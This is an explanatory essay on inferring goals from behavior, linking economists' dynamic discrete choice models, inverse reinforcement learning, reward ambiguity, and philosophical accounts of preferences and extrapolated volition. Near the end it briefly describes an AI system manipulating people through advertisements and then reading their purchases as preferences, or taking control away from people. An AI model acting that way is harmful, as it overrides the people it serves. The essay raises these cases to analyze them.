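A designer who can't write down a good reward function may try to infer one from what people do. For example, few engineers could specify in numbers what makes someone a good driver, but they can observe good drivers. Economists wanted to infer people's goals so that they could predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas had argued that patterns in past behavior are a poor guide to those effects, because people will respond to the new policy. If researchers knew what people wanted and expected, they could calculate the response.

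The economist John Rust published the standard example in 1987. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, regularly had to decide whether to replace a bus's engine. A worn engine costs more to keep running, while a new one is expensive but resets the mileage to zero. Rust used records of mileages and replacements to estimate the costs that would best explain Zurcher's decisions, assuming he weighed present costs against future ones. Economists call this *structural estimation* of a *dynamic discrete choice* model. The choice is discrete because Zurcher picks from a short list of options, and dynamic because today's decision affects the costs he faces later.

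Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. It looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behavior that scores well. Ng and Russell hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that could learn a task from demonstrations. They argued that a reward function often describes behavior much more briefly than a list of what to do in every situation.

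*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and gives examples of how each is used. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so economists had little data on what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gas could make most people better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Engineers working on Google Maps inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

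### Two explanations for inconsistent choices

Someone in Zurcher's position may replace an engine at a mileage where he once kept a similar one. A model in which he always takes the best action for a given mileage can't explain that. Rust assumed that Zurcher also responded to things missing from the records, perhaps an odd noise or an available mechanic. Economists call these unrecorded influences *shocks*.

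In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for the most random policy that matched the expert's average behavior, to avoid assuming any pattern the data didn't require. They measured randomness by *entropy*, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. Their policy is also the best one for an agent that gets a bonus for entropy on top of its reward.

The two approaches lead to the same formulas. As in Q-learning, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and γ is the discount factor. An economist would reason as follows:

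1. Zurcher takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that he sees and the researcher doesn't.
2. The shocks follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians often use for extremes such as floods. The highest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is also a Gumbel variable, which keeps the algebra simple.
3. The probability that action a comes out highest is then exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum covers every available action b. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the *softmax*.
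4. The highest total is worth V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b) on average. Therefore Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next situation. This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of what comes next.

In machine learning, the agent chooses the probabilities themselves to maximize Σ π(a)Q(s, a) + H(π). Raising π(a) slightly changes this objective by Q(s, a) − log π(a) − 1 per unit of probability. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. So π(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the softmax again. Substituting this π into the objective gives a maximum of log Σ exp Q(s, b), so the Bellman equation is the same too.

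Suppose keeping an engine is worth 2 and replacing it is worth 1. Both models predict that Zurcher keeps it 73% of the time. The actions he takes are then worth 1.73 on average, but V is 2.31. To an economist, the difference of 0.58 is the average shock attached to the action he takes. It is positive because he tends to choose the action with the more favorable shock, much as the winner of an auction tends to be a bidder who overestimated the item's value. Unlike the bidder's error, the shock is a real benefit to Zurcher. To a machine-learning researcher, 0.58 is the entropy of a choice between two actions with probabilities of 73% and 27%.

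*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the equivalence and lists its conditions. Both models must have the same situations, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one situation to another. The shocks must be independent across actions and dates, with a Gumbel distribution of mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus must have a weight of 1. The same reward then leads to the same behavior in both models, so no amount of data on situations and actions could distinguish them.

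The conditions on the shocks' mean and scale are only conventions. If the shocks have a different mean, every Q shifts by the same amount and no choice changes. If they are twice as large, doubling the weight on entropy restores the match. The Gumbel shape and the independence are real restrictions. Normally distributed shocks don't lead to the softmax, and a noisy engine will probably still be noisy next month, which would violate independence. Economists have methods for both cases, but they require much more computation, and the entropy bonus no longer matches the model in either case.

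Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness for its own sake, and the economists' explanation is certainly more natural for Zurcher. The entropy bonus is useful for a robot because it keeps the robot trying every action while it learns. The bonus is also a special case of the drift penalty that developers use on language models, in which the base policy picks all actions equally often.

Rust's method looks for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, while Ziebart's matches the expert's totals for certain features, such as miles driven on highways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two searches are the same when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both methods adjust the weights according to the gap between the expert's totals and the model's, and stop when the gap is zero, so they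 reach the same answer.

### Different rewards, identical choices

Under the softmax, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values. We can therefore infer from choices how much better one action is than another in the same situation, but not how much of that advantage is immediate reward and how much comes later.

The ambiguity has an exact form. Take any function h of the situation, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

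r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

Every action's Q in situation s then falls by the same amount, h(s), so the differences between them stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call this change *potential-based reward shaping*.

For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" switches it to the other state. Staying in A pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Now let h(A) be 0 and h(B) be 10:

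| State and action | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 1 |
| A, move | 0 | 9 |
| B, stay | 0 | −1 |
| B, move | 0 | −10 |

The altered reward gives an agent an extra 9 for moving to B and subtracts 10 one step later, which is equivalent to 9 at the time of the move after discounting. If the agent stays in B, it loses the 10 and gains another 9. The discounted loss cancels each gain, so the change doesn't affect behavior. Under either reward, an agent in A stays there 84% of the time, and an agent in B leaves 67% of the time.

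Suppose the world then changes so that "move" from A leads back to A. Both actions in A now have the same future, and only their immediate rewards differ. Under the true reward, "stay" is ahead by 1, and the agent chooses it 73% of the time. Under the altered reward, "move" is ahead by 8, and the agent chooses "stay" only 0.03% of the time. It collects an altered reward of 9 at almost every step and never reaches B, where the altered reward would offset that gain. An agent with no randomness would make the same mistake, losing 1 in true reward at every step.

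A system can therefore reproduce a person's choices perfectly in one environment and pursue a different goal in another. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic and then fails on country roads because that reward also encoded how city traffic moves.

### Results in both fields, from 1993 to 2021

Economists and machine-learning researchers worked out this ambiguity separately and with different aims. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to recover differences in Q from observed choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller and Rust's 1994 work with showing that choices alone don't determine the reward.

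In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell published a result on reward shaping, which showed how a designer could add hints to a reward function to speed up training without changing the best behavior. Their method relied on the fact that many rewards lead to the same policy, which was an obstacle for economists trying to infer preferences from choices.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, also economists, gave the fullest account in 2002. As Kang explains, they proved that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity when the discount factor and the effects of actions are known, and they showed how extra assumptions could remove it. In 2021 Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for agents with an entropy bonus. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain call this result a rediscovery in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2026).

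Cao and colleagues also proved that an observer can recover the reward, except for an added constant, by watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments. In the example, an observer who sees the agent stay in A 73% of the time after the change can infer that the reward there is 1 higher for "stay" than for "move". That difference is possible only if h(A) equals h(B), which rules out the loan.

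All of these theorems take the agent's beliefs as known. Zurcher's choices depend on how quickly he thinks engines wear out as well as on what replacements cost him. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1973 account of *radical interpretation*, or how to understand a completely unknown language, relies on a similar assumption. An interpreter has to assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true before working out what the words mean. The match is loose, since no theorem carries over, but in both cases the observer has to assume something about beliefs before inferring anything else from behavior. Neither economists nor machine-learning researchers can use their models alone to distinguish an unusual goal from a mistake.

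### Fixing one payoff in each state

The usual remedy in economics is an *anchor action*, one action in each situation whose reward the researcher already knows. For Zurcher, that might be replacing the engine, because its price is on record. The two-state example has four unknown rewards, but behavior supplies only two independent numbers, one probability in each state. Knowing the anchor action's reward in both states leaves two unknown rewards, which matches the number of probabilities.

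Suppose the researcher knows that moving pays 0 in both states. For an anchor that pays 0, V(s) equals γ times V in the state it leads to, minus the log of the probability that the agent chooses it. The agent moves 16% of the time in A and 67% of the time in B, so

- V(A) = 0.9V(B) + 1.86
- V(B) = 0.9V(A) + 0.41

The solution is 11.7 for A and 10.9 for B. Working backward through the softmax and the Bellman equation then gives the correct rewards, 1 for staying in A and 0 for staying in B.

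If the researcher had wrongly assumed that *staying* pays 0 in both states, the same method would conclude that moving costs 10 in A and pays 9 in B. Those rewards fit the original behavior perfectly, but they give a different prediction for what happens when "move" no longer leaves A. So does the crudest possible estimate, which uses the log of each choice probability as the reward and amounts to pure imitation:

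| Reward | Stays in A, before the change | Stays in A, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 84% | 73% |
| Altered reward, with h(B) = 10 | 84% | 0.03% |
| Wrong anchor: staying pays 0 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| Logs of the choice probabilities | 84% | 84% |

Experts disagree about how strong an assumption an anchor is. Kang calls it a normalization, not a restriction, because any behavior the model allows can be explained by some reward with that anchor. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions. Kang's view holds for explaining observed behavior, but Rawat and Rust's is the better guide to predicting what an agent will do in a changed world.

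Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logs of the choice probabilities are enough to compare two policies in an unchanged environment, so this comparison needs no anchor. In the original version of the example, starting from A, an agent that always stays earns a total of 10, while one that always moves earns 0. If the logs serve as the reward, the totals are −1.7 and −11.7, which are both wrong but still differ by 10.

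Researchers can sometimes check their assumptions against an experiment, which is useful because different assumptions can fit existing data equally well. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a dynamic discrete choice model to families in the control group of a Mexican school-subsidy program. The model accurately predicted how families who received the subsidy would behave.

### Two decades apart

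Rust had published the softmax and its Bellman equation by 1988. Machine-learning researchers reached the same equations in 2010, after several attempts. Ng and Russell's original method looked for a reward under which the expert beat every other policy by some margin, which suits a flawless expert better than one who makes mistakes. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used the softmax for present choices but calculated future values as if the agent would always take the best action from then on. A 2008 method from Ziebart and colleagues predicted nearly 80% of the routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on held-out trips. But it counted randomness in the environment as well as in the agent's choices, which biased it toward risky behavior when outcomes were uncertain. The 2010 version removed this bias by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, which gave it the same equations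 as Rust's.

Rawat and Rust say that the two fields began independently, and Sanghvi and colleagues agree. Rust is not a neutral judge of who was first, and neither paper documents what Ziebart had read. The derivations are better evidence. Ziebart's starts from a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 for drawing conclusions from incomplete information, and it doesn't mention unobserved shocks. Someone borrowing from Rust would have had no reason to start there.

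The problem has other names too. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which cost functions would make a given control system optimal, a question now called *inverse optimal control*. Psychologists use the term *inverse planning* for how people infer each other's goals from their actions.

Citations between economics and machine learning began to appear in the mid-2010s. Kang and colleagues trace the equivalence to a 2015 paper by Stefano Ermon and others, who modeled where herders in East Africa take their animals. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger brought Hotz and Miller's method into machine learning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017).

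In 2021 Sanghvi and colleagues described the connections they had found among four methods as "previously unknown". Their paper cites the 2017 work by Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, who were also among its co-authors, but not Ermon's. It gives a more complete account than either earlier work, though the basic link between the fields was no longer new. As late as 2024, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues derived the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks, which Rawat and Rust count as an independent rediscovery of the economists' approach.

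Distance can't explain all of this, because Robert Miller was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where Ziebart wrote his doctoral thesis on the entropy method.

### Faster methods and larger problems

Hotz and Miller's method was useful to machine-learning researchers because it saves a great deal of computation. Rust's original method and Ziebart's method both solve the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward. Hotz and Miller instead estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data, then calculate future values by assuming that the person will keep choosing that way. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, most of the computation needs doing only once.

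Sharma and colleagues reported that this made inverse reinforcement learning up to five times faster than a standard entropy method, with no loss in reward quality. Sanghvi and colleagues measured larger speedups, from 13 to 103 times. On their largest grid, training time fell from almost three hours to under two minutes. In one environment with few demonstrations, however, the slower method found better rewards. It needed only the expert's average features, which it could estimate from a few examples, whereas the faster method needed good estimates of the choice probabilities in each state. With plenty of data, the methods performed about equally well.

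Economists needed methods for large problems. A computer can solve Zurcher's problem almost instantly when there are 20 possible mileages. If the researcher adds ten more variables with about 20 values each, the number of situations passes ten trillion, and methods that calculate a value for each one become impractical. Machine-learning researchers handle such problems by training a neural network to approximate the values.

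Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt have brought some of these techniques into economics. They combine Hotz and Miller's method with *temporal-difference learning*. Like Q-learning, it updates its estimates from the situations that actually came next, so the researcher doesn't need a model of how each action changes the world.

Kang and colleagues go further with a method called GLADIUS. It fits the observed choices while penalizing violations of the Bellman equation for the anchor action. The difficulty is that the data show only one next situation for each choice. If V varies by chance from one possible next situation to another, the average squared error is

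(true error)² + γ² × the variance of V(s′).

Minimizing this would partly mean minimizing the variance in V(s′) that comes from chance in the next state. GLADIUS therefore trains one neural network to estimate Q and another to estimate the average of V(s′), and uses the second to subtract that variance. The reward for any action is then its Q minus γ times the average.

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulated buses whose true costs they knew. They compared it with Rust's method, which they gave the correct form of the costs and the exact probabilities of wear, and with two popular techniques from machine learning. One was IQ-Learn, which matches how often an expert visits each situation and takes each action. The other was *behavioral cloning*, which only imitates choices. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards, using data from 1,000 buses:

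| Method | Mileage only | With 100 irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 0.5% | 11% |
| Rust's method, with extra information | 0.7% | Not feasible |
| IQ-Learn | 113% | 321% |
| Behavioral cloning | 72% | 289% |

The large errors in the last two rows come mostly from the identification problem. Neither technique uses an anchor or enforces the Bellman equation, so neither can identify the true reward among those that fit the data.

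GLADIUS's narrow win over Rust's method mainly reflects its accuracy at low mileages. Simulated managers usually replaced engines early, so nearly all the test data came from mileages of 1 to 5. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in the sample that Kang and colleagues break down, the true cost of keeping the engine was 10. GLADIUS estimated 9.4 and Rust's method 10.1. A researcher asking what would happen if engines became much more expensive would need accurate estimates at such high mileages, so knowing the correct form of the costs would be more useful than having a flexible network.

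When the goal is only to imitate, inferring a reward may not be worth the effort. Kang and colleagues also compared the methods on three simple control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft. Behavioral cloning did about as well as GLADIUS, and slightly better in most comparisons where the two differed.

Machine-learning methods also rarely come with valid confidence intervals. Economists have long had them, but only for models in which the researcher specifies the form of the reward in advance, and the intervals can be badly wrong if that form is wrong. Van der Laan and colleagues provide intervals without requiring the researcher to specify the reward's form. These cover quantities such as the value of a policy if some actions were no longer available, and they correct for the errors that flexible estimates of behavior introduce. Their guarantees hold for large samples and still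 depend on the softmax model being right.

### An exact match under stated conditions

Dynamic discrete choice with independent Gumbel shocks is mathematically equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with the corresponding entropy bonus. Any theorem about how rewards produce choices, or about what can be inferred from choices, therefore applies to both. The match is only partial for economic models with other kinds of shock, and for methods like Ng and Russell's that don't use the softmax.

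The choice rule and its Bellman equation were duplicated, probably in 2010 and, by Rawat and Rust's account, again in 2024. The theorem that rewards are ambiguous only up to shaping was also proved twice, in 2002 and 2021. Hotz and Miller's shortcut was clearly missed. It was published seven years before Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, it holds under the assumptions of Ziebart's method, and it greatly reduced computing time once someone tried it.

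Machine-learning researchers knew about the ambiguity, since Ng and Russell had co-written the shaping paper the year before. But they made little use of the economists' remedy. In 2017 Justin Fu and colleagues tried to separate the true reward from the shaping term by training a network for each. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. An agent trained only to imitate failed completely, while one trained with Fu's reward learned to crawl. According to Kang, however, the separation is guaranteed only if the reward doesn't depend on the action, each action's effect is certain, the situations are sufficiently connected and training succeeds perfectly.

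Economists can rarely assume that rewards don't depend on actions. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang studied readers of serialized fiction, who either pay for the next episode or stop. They kept Fu's networks, which could take in the text of the episodes, and anchored the rewards by setting the payoff of quitting to zero.

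## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A woman sets her alarm for seven every night, then switches it off every morning and sleeps until eight. She may want to get up but lack the self-control to do it, or she may be better off asleep and be making a mistake when she sets the alarm. We can't use Rust's and Ziebart's models to tell which is true, because they treat departures from the best choice as random, and she does the same thing every day.

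In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn about a person without assuming anything about how rational that person is. They divide the person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

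Even then, many combinations of planner and reward function fit:

| Explanation of the alarm | What would help her |
|---|---|
| She wants to get up, and sleeping in is a mistake | A louder alarm |
| She wants to sleep in, and setting the alarm is a mistake | No alarm |
| She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and makes no mistakes | Leaving her alone |
| She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option | Preventing both actions |
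| She wants nothing, and follows a fixed routine | Nothing |

The last three explanations fit any behavior. The third assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The fourth reverses the sign of that reward and treats her as an *anti-rational* agent, who minimizes reward instead of maximizing it. Any other explanation can be reversed in the same way. If a planner p turns R into her behavior, another planner can turn −R into the same behavior by flipping the sign first. If R describes her real goals, an AI system that mistook −R for them would work against all of them.

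Observing the woman in more environments doesn't help, because these explanations already agree about what she would do in all of them, though a second environment can rule out some reward functions when an agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever an AI system does for her, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behavior.

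### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Their argument has three steps:

1. Every explanation can generate the behavior, by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself.
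2. The last three explanations in the table need only that program and a few short instructions. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing the signs also takes only a few instructions, so every explanation has an opposite of nearly the same length.

The explanation a sensible observer would give can therefore be only a few instructions shorter than its rivals, if it is shorter at all. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that it is longer, because it has to include much that the behavior alone doesn't determine. For instance, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price is due to bias.

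This last part is a conjecture. It could be wrong if goals and planning really do produce human behavior, because the shortest program for the behavior might contain both. Even then, the sensible explanation would only be about as short as the others, and its opposite would be just as simple. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

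Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. It can't get these from behavior. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Looking inside an agent may help separate its preferences from its mistakes. In one example, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is playing as if he holds it. She stays in, either because she wants the money and trusts the odds or because she wants Bob to win and believes he has the winning hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's behavior. But the observer would have to know what each variable in the program stood for, and nobody has labeled the variables in a human brain.

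### The same argument in economics

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, had made the central point nine years earlier. He describes choices as the result of preferences and a decision process, and warns that economists can't tell good from bad unless they exclude "masochistic decision processes that select the worst alternative". He expected readers to accept that exclusion readily, but thought it was harder to decide which other processes to exclude.

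Suppose getting up makes a woman worse off by 6 units in the morning and better off by 8 later in the day. In a common model of impatience, she gives half weight to everything that isn't immediate. At night, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so getting up seems worth (8 − 6)/2 = 1, and she sets an alarm. In the morning, the loss is immediate, so getting up seems worth 8/2 − 6 = −2, and she goes back to sleep.

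Two readings of her mistake predict exactly the same choices but lead to opposite advice. On the first, she gives the present too much weight. Without that error, getting up is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so she should get up. On the second, she really does care half as much about each period as about the one before, and her mistake is to worry too much about the distant future. Getting up is then worth 8/2 − 6 = −2 in the morning and 8/4 − 6/2 = −1 even at night, so she should stay in bed.

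Bernheim doubts that brain scans would separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Researchers have found that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions, but a scan can't show which region holds the preference and which the bias.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices can't reveal well-being, even if people are perfectly rational and the data are unlimited, because having an option can itself make someone better or worse off. In one of their examples, a person who always shares money may do so only to avoid guilt, and would be happier with no chance to share. Asking the person whether to remove the chance doesn't help, because choosing to remove it might cause just as much guilt.

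One way to separate preferences from mistakes is to start with cases where the preferences are obvious. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a woman has just seen a coin land heads three times. She chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If she values money equally however the coin lands, she must think that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

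An economist who knows this can work out what she likes in less obvious cases. Suppose that, again after three heads, she can choose between two bets. The first gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, and the second gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she picks the first, she gives up a piece of fruit to get the oranges on tails, the side she expects, so she must like oranges more. An economist who assumed that she understood coins would find her choices baffling.

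Kőszegi and Rabin prefer this account to one in which she enjoys betting on tails, partly because it is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that simplicity isn't enough. The same choices fit a woman who hates money, hates oranges even more than apples and always picks the worst bet. We exclude her by assuming that people prefer more money to less, which is hard to dispute but doesn't come from the data.

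In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a similar method in machine learning. They used tasks with known goals to train a model of how people plan, then used the model to infer goals in other tasks.

### When the mistake has two possible sources

Sometimes we can tell that someone made a mistake but not which of their choices was mistaken. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, give the example of a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for one during labor. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she lacked the self-control to carry out her plan. Kőszegi and Rabin hope economists can find other predictions on which these two explanations differ.

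Experience might help distinguish a misjudgment of pain from a lack of self-control, since it should correct the misjudgment more readily. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) similarly assumes that some mistakes disappear once people have experienced their options. But experience doesn't always correct a misjudgment. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose offered less than those in withdrawal, although all of them had felt the craving many times.

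People's views of their own choices are another source of evidence. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then pointed out where their choices between lotteries broke those rules. Many changed their choices to fit the rules, which seems a good reason to call the original choices mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people sometimes changed their minds about the rules themselves after hearing an argument, so whether a choice counts as a mistake may depend on how the researcher presents the question.

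In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid the problem by ranking options from a person's choices instead of inferring hidden goals. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking has no cycles, and no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

This approach excludes the anti-rational agent by definition, because what people choose is what counts. It also can't settle the alarm case, since the woman chooses one thing at night and another in the morning. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to disregard some choices, such as those made in confusion, which would resolve the conflict. But the analyst then needs a way to recognize a mistake, which is the original problem. For an AI assistant, having no view on the alarm may still be better than making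 a confident guess.

### Charity toward strangers

Philosophers came to a similar problem through language. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", or as "part of a rabbit" if the translations of other words are adjusted to match. Quine argued that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this means that no way of determining people's meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct.

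Davidson held that what people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. Someone who says "it's raining" in bright sunshine may be wrong about the weather or may mean something else by "raining". His *principle of charity* is the assumption that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent with one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two parts correspondence and coherence.

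David Lewis's version is closer to the alignment problem because it includes desires. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis requires that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his actions, which excludes the anti-rational explanation. But the interpreter could still say that Karl desires whatever he does. So Lewis also requires, as his form of charity, that Karl's beliefs and desires be reasonable for someone with his history.

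Armstrong and Mindermann allow that an agent might be anti-rational. Davidson would have denied this, because he thought a creature had to be largely rational to count as having beliefs and desires at all. On his view, an agent that always minimizes its reward is just an ordinary agent whose reward we have written with the wrong sign. That is probably right about people, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because a program that extracts a reward and then maximizes it will do great harm if the sign is wrong.

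The principle of charity also helps little with the alarm example, because we can interpret the woman as mostly rational, with ordinary desires, whether her mistake is setting the alarm or ignoring it.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to ignore what people choose and ask what they would choose without their mistakes. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. She wants to drink from the glass, but she wouldn't if she knew what was in it.

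A fully informed version of a person may not want what the actual person needs. Someone who hopes to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't, because she would already know. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton therefore identified a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi had proposed related ideas. Connie Rosati called such accounts *ideal-advisor theories*.

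In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed something similar, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. He described it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds better self-knowledge and self-control to these conditions. The system would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings.

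*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) points out that the proposal has a different purpose from Railton's theory. Railton wanted to define what is good for a person, so one convincing counterexample could refute his definition. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure for finding out what is good for people accurately enough to act on, which can still work if it makes some errors.

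A long comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently by Yudkowsky, describes how the procedure might work. The AI system builds a model that predicts a person's decisions and separates the person's values from their beliefs. It then replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again, so that the person who reached for the bleach gets water instead.

The second step requires a separation that behavior doesn't determine. If the system can tell what the person believes, correcting those beliefs may be fairly safe. Even the anti-rational explanation still leads to a glass of water when rerun with true beliefs, because the two reversed signs cancel. But coherent extrapolated volition also depends on what people would choose with better self-control. For the woman with the alarm, that means deciding in advance whether the plan she makes at night should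 control what she does in the morning, and therefore which of her choices is the mistake.

### Objections to the ideal advisor

David Sobel raised the best-known objections in 1994. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so they would have many ideal advisors, who might disagree. Choosing the advisor from one moment seems arbitrary.

Two other objections concern how the advisor could become fully informed. Sobel argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another without bias. To avoid this bias, an advisor might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be a poor guide to what it was like, and the process might drive the advisor insane.

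Sobel's last objection is that an advisor used to near-perfection might see an ordinary life the way we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

Rosati raised a further problem in 1995. Someone who had taken in all that information might have such a different personality that it is unclear why the original person should accept their advice. The AI proposal has the same problem, because people might reasonably refuse to be governed by the wishes of versions of themselves that they wouldn't recognize.

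Muehlhauser and Williamson think the AI proposal can avoid most of Sobel's objections. They borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which the system simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and in different ways, and lets them vote and trade. The versions can then disagree, and nobody has to live through every life and forget each one. The objection about being better off dead remains. Muehlhauser and Williamson also concede that no member of the parliament could compare every possible life, that the result could depend on which versions are included, and that the simulated people might deserve moral consideration.

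One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as a final solution to conflicts between people. Muehlhauser and Williamson would presumably answer that a rough procedure is enough. That is reasonable when the versions of the person mostly agree, but when they don't, the outcome depends heavily on the voting rules.

The comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, argues that living a life isn't always the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he wouldn't want an AI system to give him any for that reason.

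The same commenter attributes the "better off dead" objection to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, with losses counting about twice as much. An extrapolated person would have to drop this habit to have consistent preferences, and would then see improvements to an ordinary life as improvements. This may well answer Sobel, but it assumes that feeling losses more strongly is an error rather than part of what people care about. Another reader pointed out that an advisor with access to a wonderful life would recommend sharing it rather than recommend suicide.

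### Whether preferences are the right target

All these proposals are meant to identify preferences that are really the person's own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, questions that goal. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that people can have values they can't rank against each other. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. Such standards give an AI assistant some guidance about the alarm, because a good human assistant would ask the woman what she wanted instead of quietly moving it.

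Preferences also change, and an AI system may cause the change. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they like the product. A system that served an irrational person's preferences perfectly might take control away from that person. In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment when preferences can change. Each either allowed the system to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be useful. Sobel's problem of too many voices is harder to solve when the system can influence which voices there are.

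### An exact match and two partial ones

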